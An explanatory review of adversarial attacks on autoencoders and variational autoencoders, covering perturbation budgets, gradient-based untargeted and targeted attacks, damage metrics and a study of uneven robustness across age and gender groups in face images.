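# Untargeted and targeted adversarial attacks as tests of autoencoder robustness

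## What is an autoencoder, and what counts as breaking one?

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. People use autoencoders to compress images, remove noise and detect anomalies, and one family, the variational autoencoder, also generates new data. Like image classifiers, autoencoders are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which a small, carefully chosen change to the input, often hard to see, can make the rebuilt output badly wrong. Researchers use these attacks to test how robust a model is, but they have tested autoencoders this way much less than classifiers. Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, compared four earlier surveys of attacks on machine learning and found that none covered attacks on autoencoders.

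### Encoder, latent code, decoder

A handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, is 28 pixels by 28, so the network receives it as a list of 784 numbers. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns this list into a much shorter one, the latent code. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016), one of the first papers to attack these models, used codes of 20 numbers for MNIST. The second half, the decoder, turns the 20 numbers back into 784. Its output for the unmodified image is the clean reconstruction, and the distance between that output and the original image is the reconstruction error.

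Training searches for the encoder and decoder that minimize the average reconstruction error. *Autoencoders* (Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes, 2020) points out that a network with no further constraint could simply copy its input, making the code identical to the image. The usual remedy is a bottleneck, a code shorter than the input. Twenty numbers can hold roughly which digit it is, how it slants and how thick the stroke is, but not every pixel. The autoencoder therefore reconstructs the unattacked 7 as a slightly smoothed 7, with a reconstruction error above zero.

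### Codes with a spread, and codes in layers

Most of the attack literature concerns the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. Its encoder does not output a single code. For each latent number it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the model then samples a code, z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise from a standard normal distribution. Training maximises

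$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

with β = 1 in the original version. Here q(z|x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to the image x. The left-hand term is large when the decoder can rebuild x from codes sampled out of that distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another, so the right-hand term is a penalty on latent distributions that stray from p(z), a fixed prior that is usually a standard normal distribution.

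Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) later added the weight β in *Beta-VAE*, hoping to get codes in which each number stands for one recognisable property of the image. A larger β reduces accuracy. In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) trained such models on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Raising β from 1 to 10 cut the KL term from 15.1 to 3.9 but worsened the fit to the data (the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, rose from 233.9 to 250.6).

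A higher β can also make a VAE's output change more smoothly, which bears on robustness. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) trained two models on pictures of a single blob in different positions. In the plain VAE, a small step in the latent code mostly moved the blob a little, but in some places it made the blob jump or produced two blobs. An attacker looks for such jumps. With β at 150, small steps gave small movements.

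Sampling also makes a VAE's output for the same image vary slightly from one pass to the next, even without an attacker. To account for this, Tabacof and colleagues averaged over 100 samples for each measurement, while *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2021) used the decoder's output for the mean code as a fixed reference.

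Larger models, usually called hierarchical VAEs, stack several layers of latent variables. Generation starts at the top layer, each layer conditions the one below it, and the image comes last (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). The best-known example in this literature is *NVAE* (Vahdat and Kautz, 2020), which has a small grid of latent variables at the top and finer grids further down. The top of the hierarchy captures long-range regularities, such as an even skin tone across a face, and the lower groups supply local detail. In *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images*, Child (2020) found that the first few low-resolution layers of a similar model, trained on 256-by-256-pixel face images, almost wholly determined the global features of the picture, though they held less than 1% of the latent variables. Anyone who attacks "the latent code"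 of such a model therefore has to specify which layers.

### What the attacker may do

The attacker leaves the trained network alone and changes only the input, adding a perturbation δ to the image x. The attack tests robustness only if the size of δ is limited, because an attacker who can replace the 7 with a 3 will get a 3 back even from a model that works correctly. The largest perturbation allowed is called the budget, and it must be stated together with the norm used to measure the size of δ.

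Two norms are common. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the perturbation: square the change at every pixel, add up, take the square root. The L-infinity norm is the largest change at any single pixel. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A faint haze that brightens all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8. A single black pixel turned white has size 1 in both norms. So an L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows the haze and forbids the dot, whereas an L2 budget of 1 allows the dot and forbids the haze. Image size matters too: the same 0.1 haze on a 256-by-256 colour image has an L2 size of about 44. Budgets from papers with different norms or different image sizes are not comparable at face value. (Some attackers set no cap at all and instead add a penalty on the size of δ to whatever they are optimising.)

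Nearly all the attacks in this literature are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model and can compute its gradients, the derivatives that indicate which way to change the input. A real attacker might have such access. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, imagine two people who save bandwidth by sharing a VAE. The sender transmits only latent codes, and the receiver decodes them. An attacker with a copy of the same VAE puts an altered picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes it and sends its code, but the receiver's decoder turns that code into a different picture, perhaps a request for money. Even where no real attacker would have full access, an evaluator has good reason to assume it in order to test the worst case.

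### How far a small change travels

How much can a small δ move the latent code, or the output? For small enough changes the answer lies in one matrix. The Jacobian J collects the derivative of every output number with respect to every input number. For the encoder of the digit example it has 20 rows and 784 columns, and the entry in row j and column i is the rate at which code number j changes as pixel i changes. If f stands for the encoder, then

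$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta .$$

A matrix stretches some directions more than others. The perturbations of length 1 form a sphere, which the Jacobian turns into an ellipsoid. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values, so each singular value is the stretch factor for one input direction. For example, if an encoder with two inputs stretches one direction by 8 and the other by 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the code by 0.8 if it points in the first direction and by 0.05 if it points in the second. In a real network, these directions are faint patterns spread over many pixels.

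The bottleneck limits an encoder that outputs 20 numbers to at most 20 non-zero singular values, so small changes along at least 764 of the 784 independent input directions do not change the code, to a first approximation. Random noise has no preferred direction, so on average only about 2.6% of its squared length (20 parts in 784) lies in the directions that affect the code. A model that changes little under random noise may still be fragile, which is why evaluators search for perturbations instead of sampling them.

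The Jacobian of the whole autoencoder is the decoder's Jacobian times the encoder's, as Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) set out in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*. So a perturbation can change the code a lot and the reconstructed image only a little, if the decoder shrinks that particular change.

The largest stretch factor matters most to an attacker. Khan and Storkey (2022) showed in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* that, under a small L2 budget, the perturbation that moves a VAE's code furthest lies along the direction of greatest stretch, if movement includes changes in both the mean and the spread. A single step in that direction visibly changed the reconstructions of digits, clothes and faces. They also found that raising β lowers the greatest stretch. Vahdat and Kautz had already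 penalised the largest singular value of each layer in NVAE, but to stabilise training rather than to resist attacks.

This local approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows, and under an L-infinity budget the most damaging perturbation is in general not in the direction of greatest stretch. At realistic budgets, attackers mostly build the perturbation iteratively, recomputing the gradient at each step.

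### No label to flip

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label, so an evaluator can simply count successes. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, and Kos and colleagues define the task as finding the smallest change to the input that makes the label differ from the original. In a targeted attack, the new label must be one the attacker chose in advance. Each image also has a natural margin of safety, the radius of the largest ball around it within which the label stays the same.

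An autoencoder outputs 784 pixel values and no label, which makes it hard to define a successful attack. Camuto and colleagues point out that reconstructions are continuous, that any perturbation changes the output a little, and that nothing corresponds to the sudden change of a predicted class. As the allowed perturbation slowly grows, a reconstructed 7 will lose its crossbar, then blur, then perhaps start to look like a 9, with no definite point at which the model breaks. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* likewise notes that there is "no longer a binary criterion for success".

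Tabacof and colleagues had hoped to find a clear threshold for a successful attack. They took 25 pairs of images, tried to make the autoencoder rebuild one as the other, and repeated this at 100 different trade-offs between the size of the perturbation and the closeness to the target. As the perturbation grew, the reconstruction moved closer to the target almost in proportion, with no sudden drop in distance, until the attack could get no closer. They then attacked classifiers on the same data. The probability of the wrong class jumped, but the raw scores that the classifier converts into probabilities changed in proportion to the perturbation, as the reconstructions had.

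This suggests that gradual failure is not unique to autoencoders. A classifier also changes gradually inside, but its output changes abruptly because of its last stage, which autoencoders lack and which turns scores into probabilities and then into a decision.

One way to decide whether an attack has broken an autoencoder is to add a classifier. Kos and colleagues trained one on the latent codes and counted how often an attack changed its prediction. This requires labelled data, and Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, object that it tests only whether the output belongs to the right class, not whether it reproduces the target image. The classifier also makes mistakes; Kos and colleagues found that it confidently misclassified codes far from the training data. Another option is to set a threshold by hand. Camuto and colleagues choose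 a radius r and regard a VAE as robust to a perturbation if the output is more likely than not to stay within r of the reference. This criterion is precise, but it depends on the choice of r. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an adversarial example for a VAE as an input that the model reconstructs poorly, which leaves open how poor the reconstruction must be.

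An autoencoder has no decision boundary to cross, so the evaluator measures one of two distances. In an untargeted attack, the evaluator searches within the perturbation budget for the change to the input that most alters the output or the latent code, and reports how far the output or code moved. In a targeted attack, the evaluator chooses a wrong output in advance, searches for a perturbation that produces it, and reports how close the model's output came to it. Kuzina and colleagues call these "unsupervised" and "supervised" attacks, respectively. The terms refer to whether the attacker has a target, not to how the model was trained.

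Damage usually means the distance from the clean image's reconstruction to the attacked image's reconstruction. Khan and Storkey measure from the original image instead, so their figures include the error the model makes without an attack, and an attack on a blurry model looks more damaging than it was.

A model can look robust by one distance and fragile by the other. An attack that turns the 7 into a grey smear does a lot of damage without producing anything close to a convincing 3. A small change to a contract or a medical scan could be exactly what an attacker wanted but barely count as damage. The central question in testing autoencoders by attack is which distance to measure and what the result lets us conclude about the model.

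## How does an untargeted attack measure degradation?

Besides the budget, an evaluator who runs an untargeted attack has to choose a distance to maximise and a place in the model to measure it. When the evaluator measures at the output, this is the maximum-damage attack, which Camuto and colleagues introduced for VAEs. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, write it with an explicit budget c:

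$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le c} \; \| g(z_\delta) - g(z) \|_2$$

Here g is the decoder, z is a code that the encoder samples for the clean image x, and z_δ is a code that it samples for x + δ. The latent-space version leaves the decoder out:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le c} \; \Delta\big(q(z|x+\delta),\, q(z|x)\big)$$

where Δ is some measure of how far apart two codes, or two distributions of codes, are.

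The latent-space attack takes less computation than the output-space attack, which has to run the decoder forwards and backwards at every step. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues (2025) left out the output-space attack for NVAE and for DiffAE, an autoencoder with a slow diffusion model as its decoder, because decoding took too much computation. The latent-space attack also needs less access to the model. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, assume an attacker who has the encoder but not necessarily the decoder. However, the decoder can shrink a change in the code, so the perturbation that moves the code furthest does not always ruin the reconstructed image.

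An attack can maximise one distance while its evaluation reports another. *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) maximises the distance between latent codes in what it calls a maximum-damage attack, then reports the distance between the two reconstructions. By the definition above, this is a latent-space attack with damage measured at the output. An output-space attack on the same images might have caused more damage.

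### Gradient ascent inside the budget

No formula gives the worst perturbation for a deep network, so attackers climb towards it by projected gradient ascent. (Many papers call it projected gradient descent, since maximising a distance is the same as minimising its negative.) It works like this:

1. Start from a small random perturbation δ.
2. Run x + δ through the model, compute the distance from the clean output or code, and compute the gradient of that distance with respect to every pixel.
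3. Move δ a short step along the gradient.
4. If δ has left the budget, bring it back. Under an L-infinity budget c, clip the change at each pixel to between −c and c. Under an L2 budget, scale the whole perturbation down until its length is c.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the distance stops growing.
6. Start again from a different random δ, and keep the most damaging result.

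In their 2022 paper, Kuzina and colleagues ran 500 attacks on each model, using ten random Gaussian starts for each of 50 test images and 50 rounds per start. As an added precaution, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues in 2024 normalised the perturbed image each time before passing it to the VAE, so that an attack could not succeed through odd pixel values that ordinary preprocessing would remove.

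The random start in step 1 is necessary. Attackers usually maximise the squared damage, D(δ) = ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖², where f is the encoder or the whole autoencoder. Its gradient is

$$\nabla D(\delta) = 2J^{\top}\big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big)$$

with J the Jacobian at x + δ. At δ = 0 the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. Zero perturbation is the bottom of a valley, and the floor of the valley is flat. (Without the square, the distance generally comes to a sharp point at zero, like the tip of a cone, and has no gradient there.) In a VAE that samples its codes, two passes differ anyway, so the computed gradient at zero is not exactly zero, but it reflects the sampling noise more than the model's weak spots.

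When δ is close to zero, the bracket is roughly Jδ, so the gradient is roughly 2JᵀJδ. A step of size η then multiplies the part of δ that lies along an input direction with singular value s by 1 + 2ηs². In the earlier example, the encoder stretches one direction by 8 and the other by 0.5, so with η = 0.01 the multipliers are 2.28 and 1.005. After five steps, the part of δ along the fragile direction has grown about 62-fold and the other part by 2.5%, so the attack turns towards the direction of greatest stretch without anyone computing that direction. The starting δ must already have some component along the fragile direction, and random noise does because it contains a little of every direction.

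The attack's starting point also affects its result. To a first approximation, adding a faint pattern δ to an image does as much damage as subtracting it, but in a real network the two can produce quite different wrong reconstructions. Kuzina and colleagues noticed in 2021 that different starting points produced different adversarial inputs, so they made six for each image and averaged their scores over all of them. This average describes a typical attack. An evaluator who wants to measure the worst case should instead keep the most damaging of the six.

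### Distance from what?

Camuto and colleagues write that the adversary maximises the distance between the reconstruction and the original image, but their equation uses a different quantity, the distance between the reconstruction and the clean reconstruction.

Suppose the clean reconstruction is at distance 2 from the original image, and the attack moves the reconstruction by 3. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the attacked reconstruction to the original can be anything from 3 − 2 = 1 to 3 + 2 = 5. It is 5 if the attack moves the output further in the direction of the existing error, √13 (about 3.6) if it moves the output at right angles to that error, and 1 if it moves the output back through the original and out the other side. In the last case, the attacked reconstruction is closer to the original than the clean reconstruction was, even though the attack moved the output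 by 3.

The distance from the original includes the model's ordinary error, as in Khan and Storkey's figures, but it is the relevant measure for someone who stores medical scans and wants them back intact. The choice of reference point also changes the search. Measured from the original, the squared distance at zero perturbation is already 4 in this example, and its gradient is generally not zero. An attack could therefore start at zero perturbation, and its first step would increase the existing error.

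In their equation, Barrett and colleagues compare the attacked output with a freshly sampled reconstruction of the clean image, whereas Camuto and colleagues use a fixed reference. Because of this sampling, the distance is above zero even without any perturbation. An evaluator who uses this variant should also report its value at zero perturbation, so that readers don't mistake sampling noise for damage.

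### From one score to a curve

Evaluators like this attack partly because it needs no labels and no target. The choice of target can sway a result, since some wrong outputs are much nearer than others. The attack also runs on any autoencoder with usable gradients, and it searches for a worst case, whereas random noise would give an average. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues chose it in 2024 because it lets the optimiser explore many ways of degrading the output.

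The evaluator also repeats the attack at several budgets and plots damage against budget, because a single budget can hide a difference between models. In the 2022 MNIST experiments of Kuzina and colleagues, a plain VAE and a β-TCVAE (a relative of the beta-VAE that penalises statistical dependence between the latent numbers) both kept a similarity of 0.70 between clean and attacked reconstructions at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical. At 0.2, the plain VAE fell to 0.36 and the β-TCVAE to 0.46.

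The range of budgets matters because, according to the 2024 study, differences disappear when a very low budget leaves some images undamaged or a very high one ruins every image. Kuzina and colleagues tried budgets from 0.01 to 0.5 and settled on at most 0.2 for MNIST and 0.1 for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because the photographs already looked noisy at 0.2. In 2025 Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues set a separate range for each model, 0.025 to 0.05 for NVAE and 0.21 to 0.30 for DiffAE, to balance the strength of the attack against its visibility. Separate ranges are a reasonable way to compare several attacks on one model, but these results cannot be used to rank NVAE against DiffAE, because the two ranges do not overlap and the models were trained on different photographs.

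Damage also has to be judged relative to the size of the perturbation δ. An autoencoder that copied its input perfectly would copy the perturbation too, so its damage would equal the size of δ. An L2 damage of 3 from a perturbation of length 3 is thus no sign of fragility, while the same damage from a perturbation of length 0.3 means the model amplified the change tenfold.

The attack can also run in reverse. The evaluator fixes a level of damage r and looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches it:

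$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \ge r$$

In practice, evaluators estimate an image's safety margin with the ordinary maximum-damage attack, using a procedure that Camuto and colleagues devised and Barrett and colleagues set out in full. The procedure starts with a large budget and runs several attacks from random starts. Camuto and colleagues use a starting budget of 10 and five restarts. For each attack, the procedure decodes many sampled codes and counts how often the output stays within r of the reference. If any attack pushes the output beyond r too often, the procedure lowers the budget by a fixed step and tries again. The first budget at which all the attacks fail is the estimated safety margin, an empirical counterpart to the r-robustness guarantees that Camuto and colleagues derive.

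The procedure produces a perturbation size, which an engineer can compare directly with the noise or tampering that a system is likely to encounter. But the procedure stops as soon as the attacks fail, so if they failed because the optimiser got stuck, the estimated margin is too large.

### One image or all of them

So far the attacker has built a separate perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every image. To build it, the attacker goes through the data in batches, adds δ to each image, sums the distances over the batch, and updates and clips δ as before.

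The average damage from a universal perturbation is a lower bound on the average worst-case damage from perturbations chosen separately for each image, because the universal perturbation is one of the candidates for every image. It measures a weakness that many inputs share, and it suits threats in which the attacker must choose the perturbation before seeing the image, such as a pattern stuck on a camera lens.

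A universal attack also takes much less computation than a separate attack on each image, so it can be measured on thousands of images rather than dozens, though the measurement is looser. In 2025, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues measured universal attacks on 2,000 images per configuration, but for attacks on individual images they showed only example pictures from two of the autoencoders. Their 2024 study made a perturbation for every image and, because of the computation required, used only 60 images from each group of people.

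### Which distance to use

The default measure is the L2 distance, which doesn't depend on where in the picture the changes are. Turning eight white pixels of a digit black gives an L2 distance of √8, about 2.8, the same as the faint haze described earlier. The haze leaves the digit as legible as before, but turning those eight pixels black could erase the crossbar of a 7.

MS-SSIM, the multi-scale structural similarity index, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in two images at several scales, and a score of 1 means that the images match. Kuzina and colleagues proposed in 2021 to report it twice. The similarity between the clean and perturbed inputs should be close to 1, which shows that the perturbation is hard to see, and the similarity between their reconstructions should be low, which shows that the attack worked. Tables that contain both MS-SSIM and L2 are easy to misread,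 because more damage to the reconstruction lowers MS-SSIM but raises L2.

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers. If an attack halved the brightness of every pixel in the reconstruction, the cosine distance would be zero and the L2 distance large. Cosine distance is therefore a poor measure of damage to a picture, but it can work well on internal codes whose direction carries most of the information. In the 2025 experiments it gave the strongest attacks on DiffAE. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues scored every attack on an autoencoder by L2 distance at the output, whichever distance the attacker had maximised, so the results were comparable.

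For a VAE, the codes are distributions, and the distance between them can include the spread. The Wasserstein distance measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions with independent coordinates, its usual squared form is the squared distance between the means plus the squared distance between the spreads. The KL divergence measures a shift in the mean relative to the spread. If two distributions have the same spread σ and their means differ by d, it equals d²/(2σ²). A shift of 0.1 in a mean therefore gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 whatever the spread, but a KL divergence of 0.5 if the spread is 0.1 and only 0.005 if the spread is 1. An attacker who maximises KL therefore concentrates on the latent numbers to which the encoder gives the smallest spread, whether or not the decoder makes much use of them.

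Kuzina and colleagues compared the distance between means with three versions of the KL divergence on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and none of them consistently gave the strongest attacks. An evaluator who wants a worst case should probably try several measures.

Camuto and colleagues also use a measure that involves the probability of the original image. The decoder of a VAE assigns a probability to every possible image, given a code. They encode the attacked image, ask how probable the original image is under that code, and report the relative change in log-likelihood:

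$$\left|\frac{\log p(x|z^*) - \log p(x|z)}{\log p(x|z)}\right|$$

with z the clean code and z* the attacked one. This brings back the original image as the reference point. For a decoder with Gaussian noise of fixed size, the log-likelihood is, up to constants, the negative squared L2 distance from the original. The absolute value also hides the sign, so an attack that happened to improve the reconstruction would count as degradation.

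Dividing by the clean value causes a subtler problem, because the same absolute drop counts as a larger degradation for a more accurate model. If an attack lowers the log-likelihood of an accurate model from −80 to −100 and that of a poor model from −200 to −220, both lose 20, but the degradation is 25% for the accurate model and 10% for the poor one.

### Stable because it is poor

That last example is a mild case of a general weakness in the measure, which can make a poor autoencoder look robust. An autoencoder that returns the same grey square for every input is useless, but its damage is zero at every budget and its MS-SSIM between clean and attacked reconstructions is 1. Less extreme models also benefit. If a model reconstructs a 3 and a 7 as nearly the same blur, an attack can do little to change the output.

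The 2022 results of Kuzina and colleagues contain a real instance. On MNIST, a beta-VAE kept more of its reconstruction under attack than a plain VAE:

| MNIST model | Similarity at budget 0.1 | Similarity at budget 0.2 | Clean reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.70 | 0.36 | 579 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.75 | 0.50 | 824 |

The beta-VAE looks more robust, but its error (last column) is 42% higher, so some of its stability may come from reconstructing less of the image. Poor reconstruction does not guarantee a good score, though. On Fashion MNIST, the beta-VAE had a larger clean error (1,021 against 814) and also a lower similarity under attack (0.52 against 0.59 at a budget of 0.1).

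Barrett and colleagues controlled the trade-off more directly by training VAEs with a cap on how much the encoder and the decoder could each amplify any change in its input. They estimated safety margins with maximum-damage attacks. Lower caps gave larger margins but worse reconstructions. Caps between about 5 and 10 were useful; lower ones degraded reconstructions too much, and higher ones left the models about as fragile as ordinary VAEs. Camuto and colleagues likewise warn that too large a β ruins reconstructions.

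The remedy is to report the clean reconstruction error next to the damage, preferably for each image. If two models have the same clean error but different damage curves, they differ in stability. If their clean errors also differ, an evaluator cannot tell from the curves alone how much of the gap is due to robustness and how much is due to blur.

### Through the mean or through the spread

A perturbation can change the mean or the spread that a VAE's encoder outputs. Camuto and colleagues tested which matters more, because they assume in their theory that an attack affects only the mean. They ran maximum-damage attacks on VAEs trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They used 25 images per model and capped the perturbation's L2 norm at 10. The perturbation affected only the mean in one condition, only the spread in another, and both in a third.

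Attacks through the mean did clearly more harm than attacks through the spread on all three datasets, and the mean caused most of the damage in the combined attack. A plausible reason is that shifting the mean moves every sampled code in the same direction, while widening the spread scatters the codes around the original centre, where many still decode well.

The result helps to explain why no latent distance outperformed the others in Kuzina and colleagues' comparison: if most of the damage comes from changes in the mean, a distance that ignores the spread misses little. It also supports their 2021 shortcut of attacking the mean alone. The evidence is fairly narrow, because the networks were small and fully connected, and the cap of 10 allows a change of about 0.36 at every pixel of a 784-pixel digit, which is easily visible. The result does not establish whether the mean dominates as strongly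 under faint perturbations or in a deep hierarchical model.

### Damage across age and gender

An average damage score can hide large differences between inputs. In 2024, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues looked for such differences between groups of people in CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 photographs with labels that include gender and whether the person looks young. Combining these two labels gives four subgroups, the largest being young women and the smallest old women.

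The researchers trained three VAEs, with β at 1, 5 and 10, and drew 60 random images per subgroup from the training data, on which they expected the models to be most robust. For each image and model, they built a perturbation under an L-infinity budget set by trial. They made the budget large enough for the perturbation to be visible because they wanted to compare groups, not to show that a hidden attack was possible.

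The attack damaged images of old people more than those of young people, and images of women more than those of men. In the plain VAE, old women had the highest median damage, and both old subgroups had a wider range of damage than the young ones. With β at 5, damage fell in all four subgroups but was still highest for old women. With β at 10, damage rose again to about the level of the plain VAE.

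Clean reconstruction error did not predict the damage. Some images of old men and women had a clean loss of only 0.02 to 0.03 but damage of 0.2 or more. Other images, mostly of young people, had a clean loss of 0.05 to 0.06 and damage no higher than 0.125. An evaluator therefore needs both clean loss and damage for individual images, too.

The researchers also noticed that attacked reconstructions of old people sometimes looked like young people. To check, they trained classifiers for gender and age and ran them on the reconstructions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, first for clean and then for attacked reconstructions.

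| Subgroup | Gender, β=1 | Gender, β=5 | Gender, β=10 | Age, β=1 | Age, β=5 | Age, β=10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 95 → 63 | 93 → 82 | 93 → 87 | 67 → 45 | 65 → 68 | 70 → 63 |
| Old men | 98 → 78 | 98 → 82 | 97 → 88 | 97 → 80 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 |
| Young women | 98 → 73 | 97 → 93 | 97 → 92 | 90 → 62 | 92 → 88 | 90 → 88 |
| Old women | 87 → 58 | 90 → 78 | 85 → 77 | 88 → 72 | 90 → 77 | 88 → 78 |

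The paper's conclusion that old women suffer the greatest loss of accuracy in age prediction holds at β = 5 and β = 10, but in the plain VAE young women lost more (28 percentage points against 17), and so did young men. The samples are also small, so the drop from 90% to 77% for old women at β = 5 represents just eight photographs.

The table also shows, though the paper does not dwell on it, that the classifiers did better on attacked reconstructions at β = 10 than on those from the plain VAE, in every subgroup and on both tasks, even though L2 damage was about as high. The attacks at β = 10 changed the pixels about as much but changed the person's apparent gender or age less often, so in this experiment L2 damage did not track change in meaning.

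The researchers first suggest that images of old women were more fragile because the models saw few of them in training. This could explain why images of old people were more fragile than those of young people, but not why images of women were more fragile than those of men, since CelebA has more women. The researchers conclude that group size matters but doesn't fully explain the differences, and suggest that variety within a group may matter too.

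The researchers' other explanation, which they infer from plots of the latent codes, is that the encoder arranges rare groups less smoothly, so that a small shift moves a code into a region dominated by the majority and the decoder then produces a majority face. On two-dimensional maps of the codes, the most damaged images tended to lie at the edges or in mixed neighbourhoods, and the least damaged ones among codes from their own subgroup. For a few old women and old men, the researchers also plotted the code before and after the attack with its nearest neighbours. After the attack, the codes of old women were among those of young women, and the codes of old men were among those of young men or young women.

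This explanation is plausible and would explain why some faces grew younger. But the evidence for it is a handful of chosen examples and maps that distort distances by flattening many dimensions into two. The researchers did not retrain a model on balanced data, which would have tested the role of scarcity directly.

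## How does a targeted attack work, and how well has it worked?

Some of the attacked CelebA faces came out younger, although the attacker had only pushed their codes away from where they started. In a targeted attack, the attacker starts with an original image x and a target image t, and searches for a perturbation δ that makes the autoencoder rebuild x as t. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues use two versions. The output-space attack compares the reconstruction with the target image:

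$$\min_{\delta} \; \| g(z_\delta) - t \|_2 + C\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Here g is again the decoder and z_δ a code that the encoder samples for x + δ. The latent-space attack compares the two latent distributions:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,q(z|t)\big) + C\,\|\delta\|_2$$

In both versions, every pixel of x + δ must stay between black and white. The size of δ has no fixed limit, but the term C‖δ‖ penalises large perturbations, and the attacker sets the constant C.

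For the usual VAE, both latent distributions are normal with independent coordinates, so the KL divergence is a sum over the latent numbers. Each contributes

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_a} + \frac{\sigma_a^2 + (\mu_a - \mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

where a marks the attacked image and t the target. As in the untargeted case, the latent numbers with a small spread count most, but here it is the spread for the target image that matters.

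A targeted attack needs no random start, because at zero perturbation the output already differs from t and the gradient is generally not zero. It also works better with a penalty than an untargeted attack does, because the distance to the target cannot fall below zero. The distance from the clean code can grow without limit, so an untargeted attack needs a hard budget. Kos and colleagues tried an untargeted version of their penalised latent-space attack, and it normally failed to produce a reasonable image for this reason.

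### What the penalty constant trades off

C sets how much closer to the target the attacker must get for each extra unit of perturbation. Suppose the latent code is a single number with spread 1 for both images, their means are 4 apart, and a perturbation of length ℓ moves the mean by 2ℓ towards the target without changing the spread. The attacker then minimises

$$\frac{(4 - 2\ell)^2}{2} + C\ell$$

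and the best length is ℓ = 2 − C/4. With C = 0 the perturbation has length 2 and the code reaches the target. With C = 4 it has length 1 and the code gets halfway. From C = 8 upwards, the best perturbation is none at all.

The same C can produce a strong attack on one model and a weak one on another. If both spreads were 0.5 instead of 1, the KL divergence would be four times as large, and C = 4 would give a perturbation of length 1.75 instead of 1. Comparing two models at a single value of C is therefore risky, and the early papers mostly ran each attack at many values.

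### The first attempts

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues credit Tabacof and colleagues with the first attacks on autoencoders, although Kos and colleagues were working on the same problem at about the same time. Tabacof and colleagues first tried to minimise the distance between the output and the target, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They then targeted the latent code, because the decoder builds the whole image from it. For ordinary autoencoders they used the L2 distance between codes, and for VAEs they used the KL divergence, which worked better.

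They also considered capping the perturbation at a size too small to see, as some attacks on classifiers do, but the reconstructions were then too far from the targets. Perturbations of a size that fools classifiers barely changed the autoencoder's output. They could tune C by hand to find compromises in which the input still resembled the original and the output resembled the target, but only for some pairs of images.

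When they varied C, they found the near-linear trade-off described earlier. It ended at a point they call the hinge, where the attacked image's code was essentially equal to the target's and a larger perturbation did not help. They measured resistance by the size of the perturbation at the hinge. By this measure, VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders, and models of MNIST digits were much more resistant than models of SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers.

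### Three attacks and a classifier as judge

Kos and colleagues considered a more concrete threat, the compression scheme with the altered kitten picture. They point out that the receiver may also decode the data some time after the sender encodes it. If a surveillance system stores its video as latent codes, an attacker might alter the footage reconstructed for later analysis.

They mostly attacked a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained together with a second network that classifies images as real or generated. They compared three attacks. The classifier attack adds a classifier that takes the latent code as input, then perturbs the image until the classifier outputs the wanted digit. The latent-space attack minimizes the L2 distance between the latent codes of the perturbed image and the target image. The output-space attack aims for the model's reconstruction of the target image instead of the image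 itself, so a perfect match is possible even if the model blurs images.

| Attack | Perturbation size (L2), MNIST | Perturbation size (L2), SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 images, MNIST | Seconds per 1,000 images, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 | 274 |
| Output-space | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 | 895 |
| Latent-space | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 | 242 |

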